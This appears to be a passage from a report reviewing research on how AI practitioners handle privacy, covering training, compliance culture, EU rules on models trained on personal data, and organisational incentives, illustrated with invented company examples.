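Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024, recruiting 276 through Prolific and 138 through online forums. Of the 414, 307 had experience developing AI. This survey was also about AI ethics, with privacy as one of nine principles, and it relied on self-reports.

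Privacy was the best-known principle, and 92.3% of people with AI experience said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. Managers reported the most familiarity with all nine principles, while security and privacy specialists reported the least with most of them, though not with privacy. The evidence for these differences between roles is weak, because the test for an effect of role on average familiarity gave a p-value of 0.10 and only 13 of the 307 people were security or privacy specialists.

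Familiarity with privacy also doesn't ensure that practitioners recognise risks in their own work. When Baldwin and colleagues asked people with AI experience to describe the privacy risks in their role, 26.5% said there were none and 28.6% preferred not to say. These percentages suggest about 49 answers, including 13 of "none". Some of these people may have worked on products without personal data. Others may have failed to recognise a risk, as the fine-tuning team did.

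Baldwin and colleagues asked each role different questions about training and support.

| Role | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Managers | 60% said their company trains employees in AI ethics |
| Developers | 60% wanted guidelines and best practices, 55% wanted to work with ethicists and legal experts, and 39% wanted support for continuing education |
| Testers | 11 of the 15 who answered called AI ethics training at least somewhat important for their role |
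| Security and privacy specialists | About a third said their company had them work with AI developers to identify risks |

The managers' figure is probably too high, since managers have some reason to report that their company trains people, and it doesn't measure the quality of the training. The developers' answers fit Lee and colleagues' finding that continuing education was the least popular form of support on offer. But guidelines and experts, as described above, help only once somebody has realised that there is something to ask, so developers may be asking for help that they would often fail to use.

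### The shortage of people who know both fields

To write a course on privacy in AI, a company needs someone who understands both subjects. Deng and colleagues say in their review that few practitioners do, but they cite the 2024 interview study by Lee and colleagues, so their claim isn't separate evidence. A lead designer working on computer vision, interviewed for that study, said the field was new and "not a lot of people have the answer", which left the designer to make the decisions alone.

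The review cites a 2023 study by Sarathy and co-authors, who found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, which limits what a result can reveal about any one person, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. Klymenko and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which machine learning practitioners knew less about privacy protections than about traditional security measures.

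The privacy specialists have the opposite gap. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, they were the group most likely to define AI as a tool for creating content, which the researchers read as a sign that they know AI more from the news than from working on it. When asked about ethical concerns over data privacy, one specialist said that the matter "is handled by other areas". Only about a dozen specialists answered, so these findings are suggestive at most.

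Deng and colleagues also report that staff with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn policies into instructions that technical teams can follow, and that technical staff struggle to explain their test results to compliance staff. A privacy course written only by a company's lawyers will probably be accurate about the law but vague about models.

Partial knowledge can also mislead people. In one fairness study in the review, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other columns can contain much of the same information. Removing only the names from customer records is a similar mistake. In both cases, people have learned which detail is sensitive, but not how a model can infer it from the remaining data.

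### Training that researchers have tried

Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024), in *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*, tested a more engaging format on 29 people at one Australian company in two one-hour workshops, one in person and one online. In each workshop, participants heard a 20-minute talk on AI ethics, filled in a questionnaire, took a quiz, discussed the answers and filled in a second questionnaire. The quiz had 13 questions about four invented scenarios and covered four principles, including privacy.

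The researchers report large gains in awareness, understanding and confidence. However, they did not ask the same questions before and after the quiz.

| | Statement before the quiz | Agreed | Statement after the quiz | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | I am aware of AI ethics | 72% | The quiz improved my awareness | 93% |
| Understanding | I have a good understanding of AI ethics | 52% | The quiz improved my understanding | 93% |
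| Confidence | I am confident in making ethical decisions about AI | 28% | I feel more confident about ethical scenarios | 86% |

Subtracting the first percentage from the second, as the researchers do, doesn't measure a gain. Someone who knew nothing and learned one fact could honestly disagree with the first statement and agree with the second. The results show that most participants felt the quiz had helped them. The talk may also have helped, but it came before the first questionnaire, so the study didn't measure what people knew when they arrived.

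The quiz scores also can't show whether participants improved, because each person took the quiz only once. The average was 46.17 out of 52, or 89%, which suggests that most people could already spot the best answer. But even the worst answer earned one point out of four, so someone answering at random would average 62.5%, enough for the quiz's "very good attempt" rating.

The study had no comparison group or follow-up, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone's work changed. Eighteen of the 29 participants had no experience developing AI. Some people left before the end because the workshops overran, and the researchers excluded them, which may have removed the less enthusiastic. They propose a proper intervention study with experienced AI developers as a next step.

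There is similarly little evidence that privacy training works in ordinary software development. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on how developers handle privacy, finds it questionable whether workshops and a set of cards meant to prompt ideas about privacy are effective across levels of experience and types of company. One workshop helped developers and product managers with little privacy expertise talk to each other, but it depended on a supportive leader. The review recommends practical education for each role, built into development work rather than added as a separate event.

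Baldwin and colleagues also call for role-specific training, and many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend that companies teach people on the job. One of them, by Madaio and co-authors in 2024, describes practitioners learning from mentors and colleagues. This could suit privacy well, because a colleague who knows the product can spot a question the practitioner hasn't thought to ask. But it is hard to arrange because there is a shortage of colleagues who know enough.

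Lee and colleagues suggest two changes to privacy training. The first is to teach practitioners how what a product's AI does, and the data it needs, lead to privacy risks. The second is to have teams simulate an attack on a product idea. The team states how it plans to use AI and what data that takes, then looks for ways it could go wrong. For the energy supplier, this exercise might bring up the case of the doctor's ex-wife before model training began. Both ideas come from research on how ordinary users learn about security, and the interviews did not test either on practitioners.

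Instead of taking a course, practitioners can answer privacy questions while they design a product, as they do with the PRIVY tool from Lee and colleagues. *PrivacyAkinator* (2026) is a study of a similar tool that asks multiple-choice questions. Developers, most of whom rated themselves beginners in privacy, covered 47% more of the relevant design decisions with the tool than with a standard method from NIST, the US standards agency.

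## Laws and company policies: why privacy work often stops at compliance

Many practitioners do privacy work mainly because the law and their company's policies require it. When Lee and colleagues asked 35 practitioners what motivated their privacy work, 19 mentioned complying with laws and policies. Nine mentioned business interests, such as standing out from competitors or reassuring nervous clients, and five mentioned a personal wish to build AI responsibly. But six of the 35 also said compliance kept them from doing more.

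### How compliance starts the work and then ends it

Suppose the team behind the meeting assistant is two weeks from launch, and an engineer wants to test whether the model repeats phone numbers from old calls. Everyone can see the harm in a delay, but she can't easily show what the company would gain from the test. If the company must document how it handles transcripts before selling the product in Europe, the work has a deadline and a penalty for skipping it, so she no longer has to persuade anyone that it is worthwhile. One machine learning engineer told Lee and colleagues that "we don't do it by choice, like it's always enforced". A researcher said that a project that neglected privacy would probably fail the company's privacy review.

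The same argument stops working once the team has met the requirement. The engineer got her time because the company needed a document, so once the document is finished, further tests have to compete with the launch for time again. A lead designer said that when she argued for more privacy protection in product meetings, her co-workers answered that the product was already compliant. She would reply that "the bare minimum is not very good". A technical lead said that his team does think about grey areas, but sets its requirements by what the law and its customers demand.

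Compliance can also replace the original goal of protecting users. Lee and colleagues point out that participants defined privacy as protecting users from harm, yet their privacy work involved little or no contact with users. For example, a lawyer can tell a team in an afternoon whether its recording notice meets the law, but finding out whether the people on the call mind being recorded takes longer, and no rule requires it.

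The interviews are stronger evidence that rules prompt privacy work than that rules stop it from going further. Without the GDPR, the lead designer's colleagues might have ignored her completely, and an interview can't show what they would have done. Not everyone stops at what the rules require, either. The engineer whose team abandoned a product idea over consent told Lee and colleagues that the planned use of data "was not clearly defined", and that the team decided "our morals won't let us do this".

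### Where guidance runs out

Nine of the 35 participants struggled to interpret privacy requirements for their own product and its use of AI. Some found the regulations complicated. Others said compliance methods for AI were too new for anyone in the company to know them well. Three found it hard to tell whether what they did was effective, partly because companies rarely publish their privacy practices. The lead designer said, "I have no visibility into what other people are doing".

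The European developers had similar complaints. Fourteen of the 25 whom Klymenko and colleagues interviewed hoped for better regulations, standards or guidelines. One wanted "clear direction and clear advice, what is okay, what is not okay", and another wanted an AI equivalent of the GDPR. Two listed unclear legal requirements among the hardest problems to address. The count of 14 covers several wishes besides clearer rules, including tighter control of training data and more safety checks before a model's release. The interviews took place before European regulators issued their main opinion on AI models.

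Practitioners' own requests may also reinforce the habit of stopping early. Four of the 35 wanted a checklist to assess their product's compliance. A user researcher thought it would be "really impactful" to have something that showed whether a team had met the company's minimum standards. Such a list would probably catch a lot of careless mistakes, but it would also give the lead designer's colleagues a stronger reason to end the discussion once they had met those standards.

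### From legal text to engineering tasks

Even a clear requirement has no effect until somebody implements it in code. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy* (Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about this work with 15 software developers in the EU and the UK, 11 recruited through Prolific and four through the researchers' own contacts. All 15 worked on software that needed a privacy policy, meaning a public notice that explains what a product does with people's data. The study covers software in general, not AI specifically.

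Where the process works, a legal team, or the data protection officer who oversees a company's handling of personal data, writes down a requirement. A developer breaks it into tasks, estimates the effort and goes back to the lawyers if some of it is impossible. The team then writes and tests the code. An architect of human resources software described a client who wanted certain people to be unidentifiable in the data. The team had to trace the data through every part of the system, including reports and many small databases, and then prove to the client that the change had worked.

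Developers also have to keep the lawyers informed, because a change in the code can make the public privacy notice false. For example, a developer who adds an analytics tool must tell the lawyers what data it collects and where that data goes. One developer's team wrote a glossary with its compliance staff to explain terms such as encryption. Another developer asked ChatGPT to summarise the privacy policies of outside tools and point out any GDPR problems.

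The process is weak in both directions because it often depends on a developer noticing a privacy issue. At one property company, requests for new features passed from senior to middle managers and then to the developers without the legal team seeing them. A senior developer there said he had to send the privacy questions back up himself, and that the company could receive a €10,000 warning notice if he missed one. Elsewhere, legal feedback arrived late in development, or product owners handled all contact with the lawyers and left developers to implement whatever they received. One developer said that privacy gets more attention when a product is first built than when it changes.

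Saha and colleagues call the result symbolic compliance. The company has a privacy policy that looks correct from outside, but the software may behave differently. An architect at a large media company said of its lawyers and privacy team, "It's all about making sure the business can't get criticized". Vague wording makes this easier. A notice that the company may use data to improve its services will remain true through almost any change to the code, but it tells users very little.

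These are the developers' accounts. Saha and colleagues did not interview the lawyers, who might reply that reducing legal risk is their job, and they did not compare any company's policy with its software. But they cite many studies that made such comparisons, and nearly all found mismatches, so the developers are probably describing a real problem.

AI makes the translation harder still, since a duty to erase someone's data has no simple equivalent in a trained model.

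### Is a model trained on personal data itself personal data?

The answer matters to the energy supplier from the previous section, whose team wants to fine-tune a chatbot on customer service records. If the finished model contains personal data, the GDPR covers the model as well as the records. The company then needs a legal ground for keeping and running the model, and must respond to customers' erasure requests. If the model is anonymous, those duties don't apply to it, but the GDPR still covers the personal details that people type into the chatbot.

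In September 2024 Ireland's regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. That December, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case.

Some cases are easy. A model that a company trains to imitate one person's voice contains personal data by design. The energy supplier's chatbot is a harder case because nobody designed it to reveal anything about past customers. The Board's view is that personal data may still remain "absorbed" in such a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person whose data went into it:

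- Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else to identify someone. Relevant factors include the time and cost involved, the technology available, and any other information that would help.

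Direct extraction from the chatbot may be unlikely if the supplier keeps the model on its own servers. Queries are a bigger problem because any customer can send them. The team has removed names and phone numbers, but the records still include the complaint from the village doctor's ex-wife, and a neighbour who asked the chatbot about cancelled accounts might recognise her in the reply. Since the test applies to each person separately, the supplier can't rely on the model being safe for the average customer. A version that only employees could use would face fewer kinds of attack, and the Board accepts that regulators may then expect a different level of testing.

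The Board leaves much of the work to the developer. It borrowed "insignificant" from EU court rulings without attaching a number to it. It lists evidence that regulators may consider, such as how the company chose its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how it tested the model against known attacks, but adds that neither the presence nor the absence of any item is conclusive. It also wrote the opinion for regulators, so a developer has to infer what to do from what an inspector might ask to see.

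Engineers must still use judgement when a test finds no leaks. Suppose the team sends the chatbot 10,000 realistic questions and finds no leak. The rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the true leak rate at about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If customers ask a million questions a month, that limit allows about 300 leaks a month, though the true number may well be zero. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether the test shows that a leak is insignificantly likely. The calculation also does not cover attackers, who choose their questions to provoke a leak. The Board warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.

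Documentation therefore matters almost as much as the model. If a regulator can't confirm from the company's records that the protections work, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the model leaks nothing.

The answer also determines what happens if the company had no right to use the training data.

| Situation after unlawful training | Position under the opinion |
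|---|---|
| The same company uses a model that still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful |
| A different company uses such a model | It should have checked that the developer did not build the model unlawfully, in more detail where the risks are higher |
| The developer has made the model truly anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

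A company with doubts about its training data has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, so regulators have one more reason to ask for proof.

The energy supplier also needs a legal ground for the training. Companies often rely on legitimate interest, which allows them to use personal data without consent if they meet three conditions. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, and the Board says that building a chatbot to assist users may qualify. The use of personal data must be necessary, which it isn't if a less intrusive method, such as training only on the agents' replies, would work well enough. The customers' interests must not outweigh the company's, which depends partly on whether someone who wrote in about a bill would expect the company to train a model on the message.

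If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add protections to reduce the impact on customers. But the Board says companies should not confuse these with measures the GDPR already requires. So a team that has taken only the required measures may not have met the conditions. The co-workers who told the lead designer there was nothing more to discuss may have been wrong about the law as well as about privacy, at least if their product relied on legitimate interest.

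### EU rules at the end of 2026

In July 2026, the EDPB released its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for comment. These are much more concrete than the 2024 opinion. They suggest that developers define exactly what to collect, consider synthetic data, leave out websites that typically contain certain kinds of data, filter what remains, and avoid sites that clearly object to scraping. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that such objections include robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone.

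This would help a company that collects its training data from the web, but the guidelines don't cover a company that trains on its own customers' messages. Some of the measures would help there too, but not always enough. For example, a filter that looks for phone number patterns will miss a mention of the doctor's ex-wife.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, are more relevant to the energy supplier's problem. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes their approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each could use to identify people. Under this approach, customer records without names would remain personal data for the supplier if it could match them to its accounts. They might be anonymous for a contractor that could not, but that would help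 the supplier little. Comments on both drafts closed on 30 October 2026, and the Board may change either text.

Companies can also learn from how regulators have handled earlier products. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and includes chapters on legal grounds and common pitfalls in documentation.

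The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, adds duties without replacing the GDPR. Its strictest requirements for permitted products apply to systems it classes as high-risk, whose providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data and keep technical documentation. A meeting assistant that only writes summaries would probably not be high-risk, but one that a manager uses to evaluate each employee's contribution could be, so the team's first decision about what the product does may also determine its legal duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that postponed deadlines for the Act have been in force since July 2026.

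The GDPR may change next, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, under one amendment information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. Another would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train AI. The IAPP reports that the first change was partly a response to a September 2025 court ruling on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and only someone with the key can easily restore them.

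On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that does not accept all of this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as a simplification of the rules. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes an earlier compromise text that would have exempted pseudonymised data held by an organisation that can't identify anyone.

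The Council's position keeps the AI provision. Cornelißen explains that it would let a company process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many providers already do this, but its legality is disputed, and the provision would settle the dispute. The provision refers to the existing article on legitimate interest, so companies would presumably still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The energy supplier would have a firmer legal basis for training, but would still have to decide which messages to leave out.

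None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations among the institutions will follow. Teams planning products for next year should work from the current GDPR.

### Stricter rules, later rules or fewer rules

Almost everyone in this debate asks for clarity, but they disagree about how the rules should change. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, supports the Commission's proposal because it considers the GDPR hard to apply and unpredictably enforced. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objected that the Council's version creates "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, similarly reports that it would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. Berjon (2026), in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, agrees that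 Europe's rules have become too complex but argues that businesses depend on reliable rules and that many of the Commission's changes would defeat their own purpose.

How clear a rule is does not determine how strict it is. The developer who wanted to know "what is okay, what is not okay" might be satisfied with a clear permission to train on customer data, but the customers might not be. Survey and interview findings that practitioners want clearer rules are therefore weak support for either side of the argument about the Omnibus.

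Klymenko and colleagues found no agreement among developers on which risks matter most, and they argue that regulating before the industry has tested its standards could force developers into poor solutions. This could easily happen. If regulators had written the most common practice of 2024 into law, they might have required companies to strip out names and phone numbers, and the energy supplier's model would have passed.

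The researchers inferred the warning rather than demonstrating it through the interviews, and several of them work for Google, which has an interest in lighter rules. But the researchers also conclude that governments can improve practice through strict rules and official guidelines that promote advanced privacy methods. Some of the developers they interviewed held similar views, and one said regulation should hinder malicious uses rather than innovation.

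The EDPB's opinion sets a goal and lets developers choose how to reach it, which avoids fixing a poor method in law but creates the uncertainty that practitioners complain about. A rule that names a method is easy to follow and check, but it goes out of date sooner than one that sets a goal, which many teams lack the expertise to apply. Worked examples for common products, which regulators could revise every year or so, would probably be the best compromise, and the web scraping draft is a step in that direction.

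Three of the 35 practitioners, however, told Lee and colleagues that designing for privacy can hold back innovation. Lee and colleagues also write that "conservative" co-workers can use privacy as a weapon against new ideas, since it is hard to argue against compliance. This claim rests on a quotation from one software engineer, which supports it only loosely. The engineer asked whether people who want to move forward have any "weapons" of their own, and said it was hard to argue with colleagues who talk about their experience or about what will happen next. The same engineer's team gave up an idea because users had not consented, so it would be unfair to read the complaint as impatience with privacy.

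The developers in Saha and colleagues' study complained more about delay than about refusal. One said that any question about data meant consulting a "huge chain" of people. Another developer's company had agreed to relax some of its documentation and testing so that small fixes could go out faster.

Still, it is plausible that people sometimes cite privacy to block ideas they dislike for other reasons, and vague rules make this easier. If nobody in a meeting knows what the GDPR requires of a chatbot's training data, a colleague can call almost any proposal too risky or almost any product compliant.

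## Incentives, power and responsibility inside companies

Organisational inertia means that established routines persist even though people inside the organisation see a need to change them. It differs from a deliberate decision to accept a risk, which someone can question. Under inertia, several people may agree that a privacy problem needs attention, but the promotion criteria, approval steps and division of work stay the same, and the product ships with the problem.

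In Lee and colleagues' 2024 interviews with 35 AI practitioners, seven said that advocating for privacy could conflict with their career incentives, because careful work takes time that their companies don't reward. Three felt powerless because other people made the decisions, and five paid no attention to privacy because another team was responsible for it.

### Privacy climate

*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022) gave an earlier account of the same forces, based on interviews with 30 software practitioners at 29 companies. Twenty-one of them lived in Sri Lanka, Brazil or Australia, so the study is a useful check on research that mostly covers North America and Europe. It deals with software in general rather than AI.

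Iwaya and colleagues use the idea of a privacy climate, which is employees' shared beliefs about what their company rewards, supports and expects on privacy. This climate can differ from the written policy. If an engineer has signed a policy that puts users first but has seen a colleague blamed for delaying a launch, the colleague's experience will probably influence her more.

Eighteen participants described their company's climate positively and 13 negatively, with at least one doing both. Eight said privacy was part of the engineering process, seven that their company took it seriously, and six that colleagues welcomed people who raised concerns. The complaints were more varied. Three said their superiors knew little about privacy, three that nobody considered it when planning future work, and two blamed deadlines.

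Many practitioners don't think their company neglects privacy. Company attitudes to privacy can also change. Iwaya and colleagues found their participants more aware of privacy than the people Hadar and co-authors interviewed in 2013 and 2014, and partly credit laws such as the GDPR. The comparison is rough because both samples are small and differ from each other. Confidentiality agreements also limited what participants could reveal about their employers, so the findings may be slightly too positive.

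### Rewards

A technical lead told Lee and colleagues that people who try to do privacy work correctly put in extra effort, complete less of their other work and get promoted more slowly than their peers. A machine learning engineer said that the company always rewarded people for delivering on time and as fast as possible, which made privacy an afterthought. Privacy work can also strain relations with colleagues. A lead designer joked that her job was to be "the buzzkill who stops other people from doing things".

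Serious privacy incidents are also too rare to show a manager which teams are careful. Suppose a careful team has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careless team has a 5% chance. Even after five years, the careless team has about a 77% chance of having had none. A manager who judges privacy work by incidents will usually be unable to tell the teams apart, but can see every month which of them ships faster.

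Privacy specialists can also struggle to get credit for their work. For *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*, Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States who identify as privacy engineers, the specialists who turn privacy requirements into technical design. Almost all said their managers evaluated them informally, through conversations and feedback rather than set measures. Some said success meant the absence of incidents, which is hard to credit to anyone. Others said privacy became visible in their company only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry.

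None of these researchers compared the promotion records of people who did and did not do privacy work, so the claim about slower promotion is based on perception. Still, an engineer who believes that privacy work will keep her from being promoted has a reason to avoid it, even if she is wrong about how her manager would react.

### Power to decide

A designer told Lee and colleagues that there was a disconnect between what individual contributors could say and who was making the decisions. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (Yao, Cheng and Guo, 2026) examines this problem in more depth through interviews with 12 UI/UX designers, who plan a product's screens and what it is like to use. The researchers chose people who already cared about privacy, five of whom had published articles or blog posts on the subject. If these designers struggle to influence decisions, indifference is unlikely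 to be the cause.

Several participants described the limits of persuasion. One said that designers could raise awareness and make suggestions, but could do nothing more if a suggestion was rejected. A freelancer had little say once the client took over the design. Another participant said that entry-level designers receive a brief from a senior colleague or manager and simply draw the screens, and that a complaint's chance of having any effect in a big company is "like zero".

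Winning the argument isn't always enough, because designers depend on developers to build their designs. One designer described developers pushing back after the handoff, when they found that a feature needed an outside service or required users to sign in. Another said she could control what users were asked for on screen but not what developers did with the data behind it.

The practitioners Iwaya and colleagues interviewed gave a much more positive account. Twenty-four of the 30 had started discussions about privacy at work, and only two said they lacked the power to make changes they thought necessary. Their jobs probably explain part of the difference. Most were engineers, architects or team leaders, who can often fix a problem in the code themselves. Eleven worked alone or in start-ups, where one person's design decision often affects the whole team.

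Practitioners may also lack the authority to solve the problems they raise. Iwaya and colleagues note that even when practitioners had spotted a problem, the solution often depended on superiors or on specialist security and privacy teams. Someone with a sympathetic manager may feel influential without having any formal power, and may realise this only when the manager leaves.

Lack of power therefore looks like a bigger problem for designers, junior staff and freelancers than for experienced engineers. This matters for privacy because designers decide what to ask a product's users for and what to tell them, so they are often well placed to notice that a feature will surprise someone.

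The designers in Yao and colleagues' study had found ways to compensate. One consultant tells clients how a café made her give her phone number to buy coffee, and how she received a stream of text messages that night. Another designer shows colleagues published examples of good and bad design. These methods may work well, but the study's only evidence is the designers' own accounts, and the methods depend on the listener's goodwill.

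### Ownership

A software engineer told Lee and colleagues that the company had a legal team for privacy, and that in the engineer's own job "we don't really look at [users'] privacy". This division is understandable, because lawyers know the rules better than engineers, and a separate team can refuse a launch that the product team badly wants.

Privacy problems can go unnoticed when engineers leave others to spot them as well as solve them. The engineer who wrote a database query may be the only person who knows which data it touches, but may assume that someone else has checked.

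The other team may not specialise in privacy either. Nineteen of Iwaya and colleagues' 30 participants said their company had a department or team for security and privacy concerns, but only eight mentioned a dedicated privacy team or person. Elsewhere, legal or security teams did the work. One software engineer said that if someone asked her company about its privacy controls, people there wouldn't know what to answer, because they always treated privacy as part of security. Such a company might protect its meeting transcripts very well against outsiders without considering whether it should keep them.

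Practitioners also disagree about who should be responsible for privacy. Thirteen of the 30 called it a collective responsibility of the whole organisation, while 12 said a system's architect bears much more of it than others. Five thought customers were responsible, since they decide which requirements the developers implement. Collective responsibility can leave each person expecting someone else to act.

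Where a company places its privacy specialists may matter more than whether it has them. Samarin and colleagues cite a study by Bamberger and Mulligan, who interviewed 53 corporate privacy officers and found better privacy outcomes at companies that placed privacy experts inside business units and made them personally responsible. A specialist who sits with the product team hears about a feature while it is still an idea. However, privacy officers have some interest in saying that privacy staff should have a larger role, so the finding needs support from other kinds of evidence.

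### How a designer's concern can disappear

The meeting assistant shows how these arrangements can combine. Suppose it sends each summary to everyone on the calendar invitation, including people who missed the call. A designer realises that an absent director could learn from a summary that a colleague is having chemotherapy. She goes to her product manager and proposes a screen where the host chooses who receives the summary.

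| Who handles it | Question they answer | Their answer | What happens to the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Does the first release need this screen? | No, because no customer has asked for it | It joins a list of later improvements as "sharing options" |
| Legal team | May the company send summaries to people the host invited? | Yes, if the notice explains it | The notice gains a sentence |
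| Privacy review | What does the product collect, where does the company store it, and which employees can open it? | The answers are satisfactory and the lawyers have approved the notice | The form has no place for it |
| Developer | Where do the recipients' addresses come from? | The calendar service supplies the invitation list | The code sends the summary to the whole list |

Each person makes a reasonable decision about their own part of the work. The product manager has postponed the screen, which feels different from rejecting it. The lawyers assume that the product team had good reason to choose the recipients. The reviewers see the lawyers' approval, and the developer follows the specification. The product still reveals the chemotherapy to the director, and there is no record that anyone considered and accepted this.

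The example is invented, but practitioners have described most of its steps. One designer in Yao and colleagues' study said that managers worried about the launch date might reject a request for more time to consider privacy. Another said that when decision-makers look for corners to cut, "privacy might be the first thing that goes". But these accounts came from different people at different companies, and none of the researchers followed one concern through a single company, so it is hard to know how often concerns disappear in this way.

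The designer could improve her chances by writing the concern into the design brief, as one of Yao and colleagues' participants does, so that it reaches the developer with the specification. The company could ask about postponed privacy concerns on its review form and require a named manager to accept the risk of each one. The manager might do so with little thought, but she would at least have to make the decision, and the designer would know whom to argue with.

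### Business advantage and personal responsibility

Besides compliance, business interest and a sense of personal responsibility motivate practitioners to protect privacy. A technical lead at a start-up told Lee and colleagues that a company in a crowded market looks for any way to seem different, and that privacy can be one. A researcher working on software for customer and staff support tickets said that clients had raised many concerns about the use of AI because some tickets dealt with sensitive personnel matters. In both cases, someone arguing for privacy can point to a sale that the company might win or lose, which is a much easier argument to make in a product meeting than one about a harm that might never happen.

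Companies have a business interest in protecting the people whose opinions affect revenue. A firm that buys an AI meeting assistant can demand that it keep recordings secure. A supplier on the call is not a customer of the company selling the assistant, and an employee who mentions her illness may have no say in which software her employer chooses. The seller could therefore satisfy every paying customer and still treat the supplier and the employee badly.

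Deng and colleagues' review found that practitioners often appeal to long-term profit and reputation when they ask leaders for support, but practitioners in many of the studies warned that these arguments tend to produce surface-level compliance. Customer requests put more immediate pressure on leaders. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers were visibly asking for it. Privacy might benefit in the same way, though customers can see explanations in a product and mostly can't see good privacy practice.

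A sense of personal responsibility can motivate people to protect privacy when the market does not. One of Yao and colleagues' participants had worked with a business analyst and a legal team who talked about privacy at length and carried out impact assessments a few years before the GDPR took effect, going somewhat beyond the rules because they thought it was right. Another began reading about privacy because a manager asked for it in the designs. Both examples suggest that people learn to care about privacy from their colleagues, so a supportive manager may do more for privacy than a policy document.

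When employees who care about privacy leave, the company loses their conviction. One participant in Iwaya and colleagues' study resigned in frustration after being unable to make the changes a system needed. Several studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe people who avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources, and others describe burnout among those who stay. If the people most likely to object keep leaving, managers will hear fewer objections over time and could easily conclude that all is well.

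### Privacy engineers

Some companies employ engineers specifically to work on privacy. The privacy engineers in Samarin and colleagues' study generally liked the work and found it intellectually exciting, and several regarded privacy as a fundamental right. But most said their job had no agreed definition. Some write code and review system designs, while others mainly explain policy and advise teams. Colleagues sometimes confuse them with security engineers.

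The job needs an unusual mix of skills. Almost all the participants stressed technical knowledge, because finding a privacy risk requires understanding how data moves through a system. Most also had to turn laws into technical requirements, assess risks, review product proposals and negotiate with lawyers, marketers and product managers. One said that much of the work was influencing people. A company that hires only for technical ability may therefore get someone who can find privacy risks but can't persuade colleagues to fix them.

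Privacy engineers' authority also depends on where the company places them. Those in legal departments could easily invoke regulations but struggled to get technical changes made. Those in engineering departments could more easily influence a system's design but had more difficulty getting approval from legal experts. Neither position gives them authority over every step needed to address a designer's privacy concern.

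Several participants had got round this by taking concerns directly to executives, and said that doing so had changed policies and brought in resources. Escalation suits serious risks raised by respected specialists, but it is impractical for every routine question, such as who receives a summary. Many people also lack the standing to do it. The junior designers Yao and colleagues heard about, who work from someone else's brief, would probably find it very hard.

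Samarin and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal referrals. Half worked at organisations with at least 100,000 employees, most were in technology, and they had 7.5 years of privacy experience on average. If even these specialists describe privacy as a struggle against short-term business goals, practitioners at smaller companies probably have a harder time, although they also have fewer people to persuade.

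### Staff, budgets and boards

Privacy specialists can't help a product team if there are too few of them. ISACA, an association for professionals in information security, governance and privacy, received more than 1,800 responses to its annual survey, *State of Privacy 2026* (2026). The median size of respondents' privacy teams was five, down from eight a year earlier, and 65% of respondents found their role more stressful than five years before. 47% said they had too few technical privacy staff, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance staff. An engineer testing what a model reveals would need help from the technical staff.

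Money is also short, with 43% of respondents calling their privacy budget underfunded and 36% calling it appropriate. Half expected it to fall in the next 12 months, 22% expected it to rise, and only 2% expected no change, which is surprisingly low for a question about budgets. These three answers add up to 74%, so unless the rest didn't know, the published figures are incomplete. The expected cuts are therefore better evidence of pessimism than of what companies will spend.

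Boards appear to support privacy more than budgets suggest. In its summary of the findings, ISACA reports that 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy adequate priority. According to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* (2026), 29% of respondents with such a board expected a budget increase, compared with 14% of those without one. Board support therefore seems to help, but most respondents who had it still did not expect more money.

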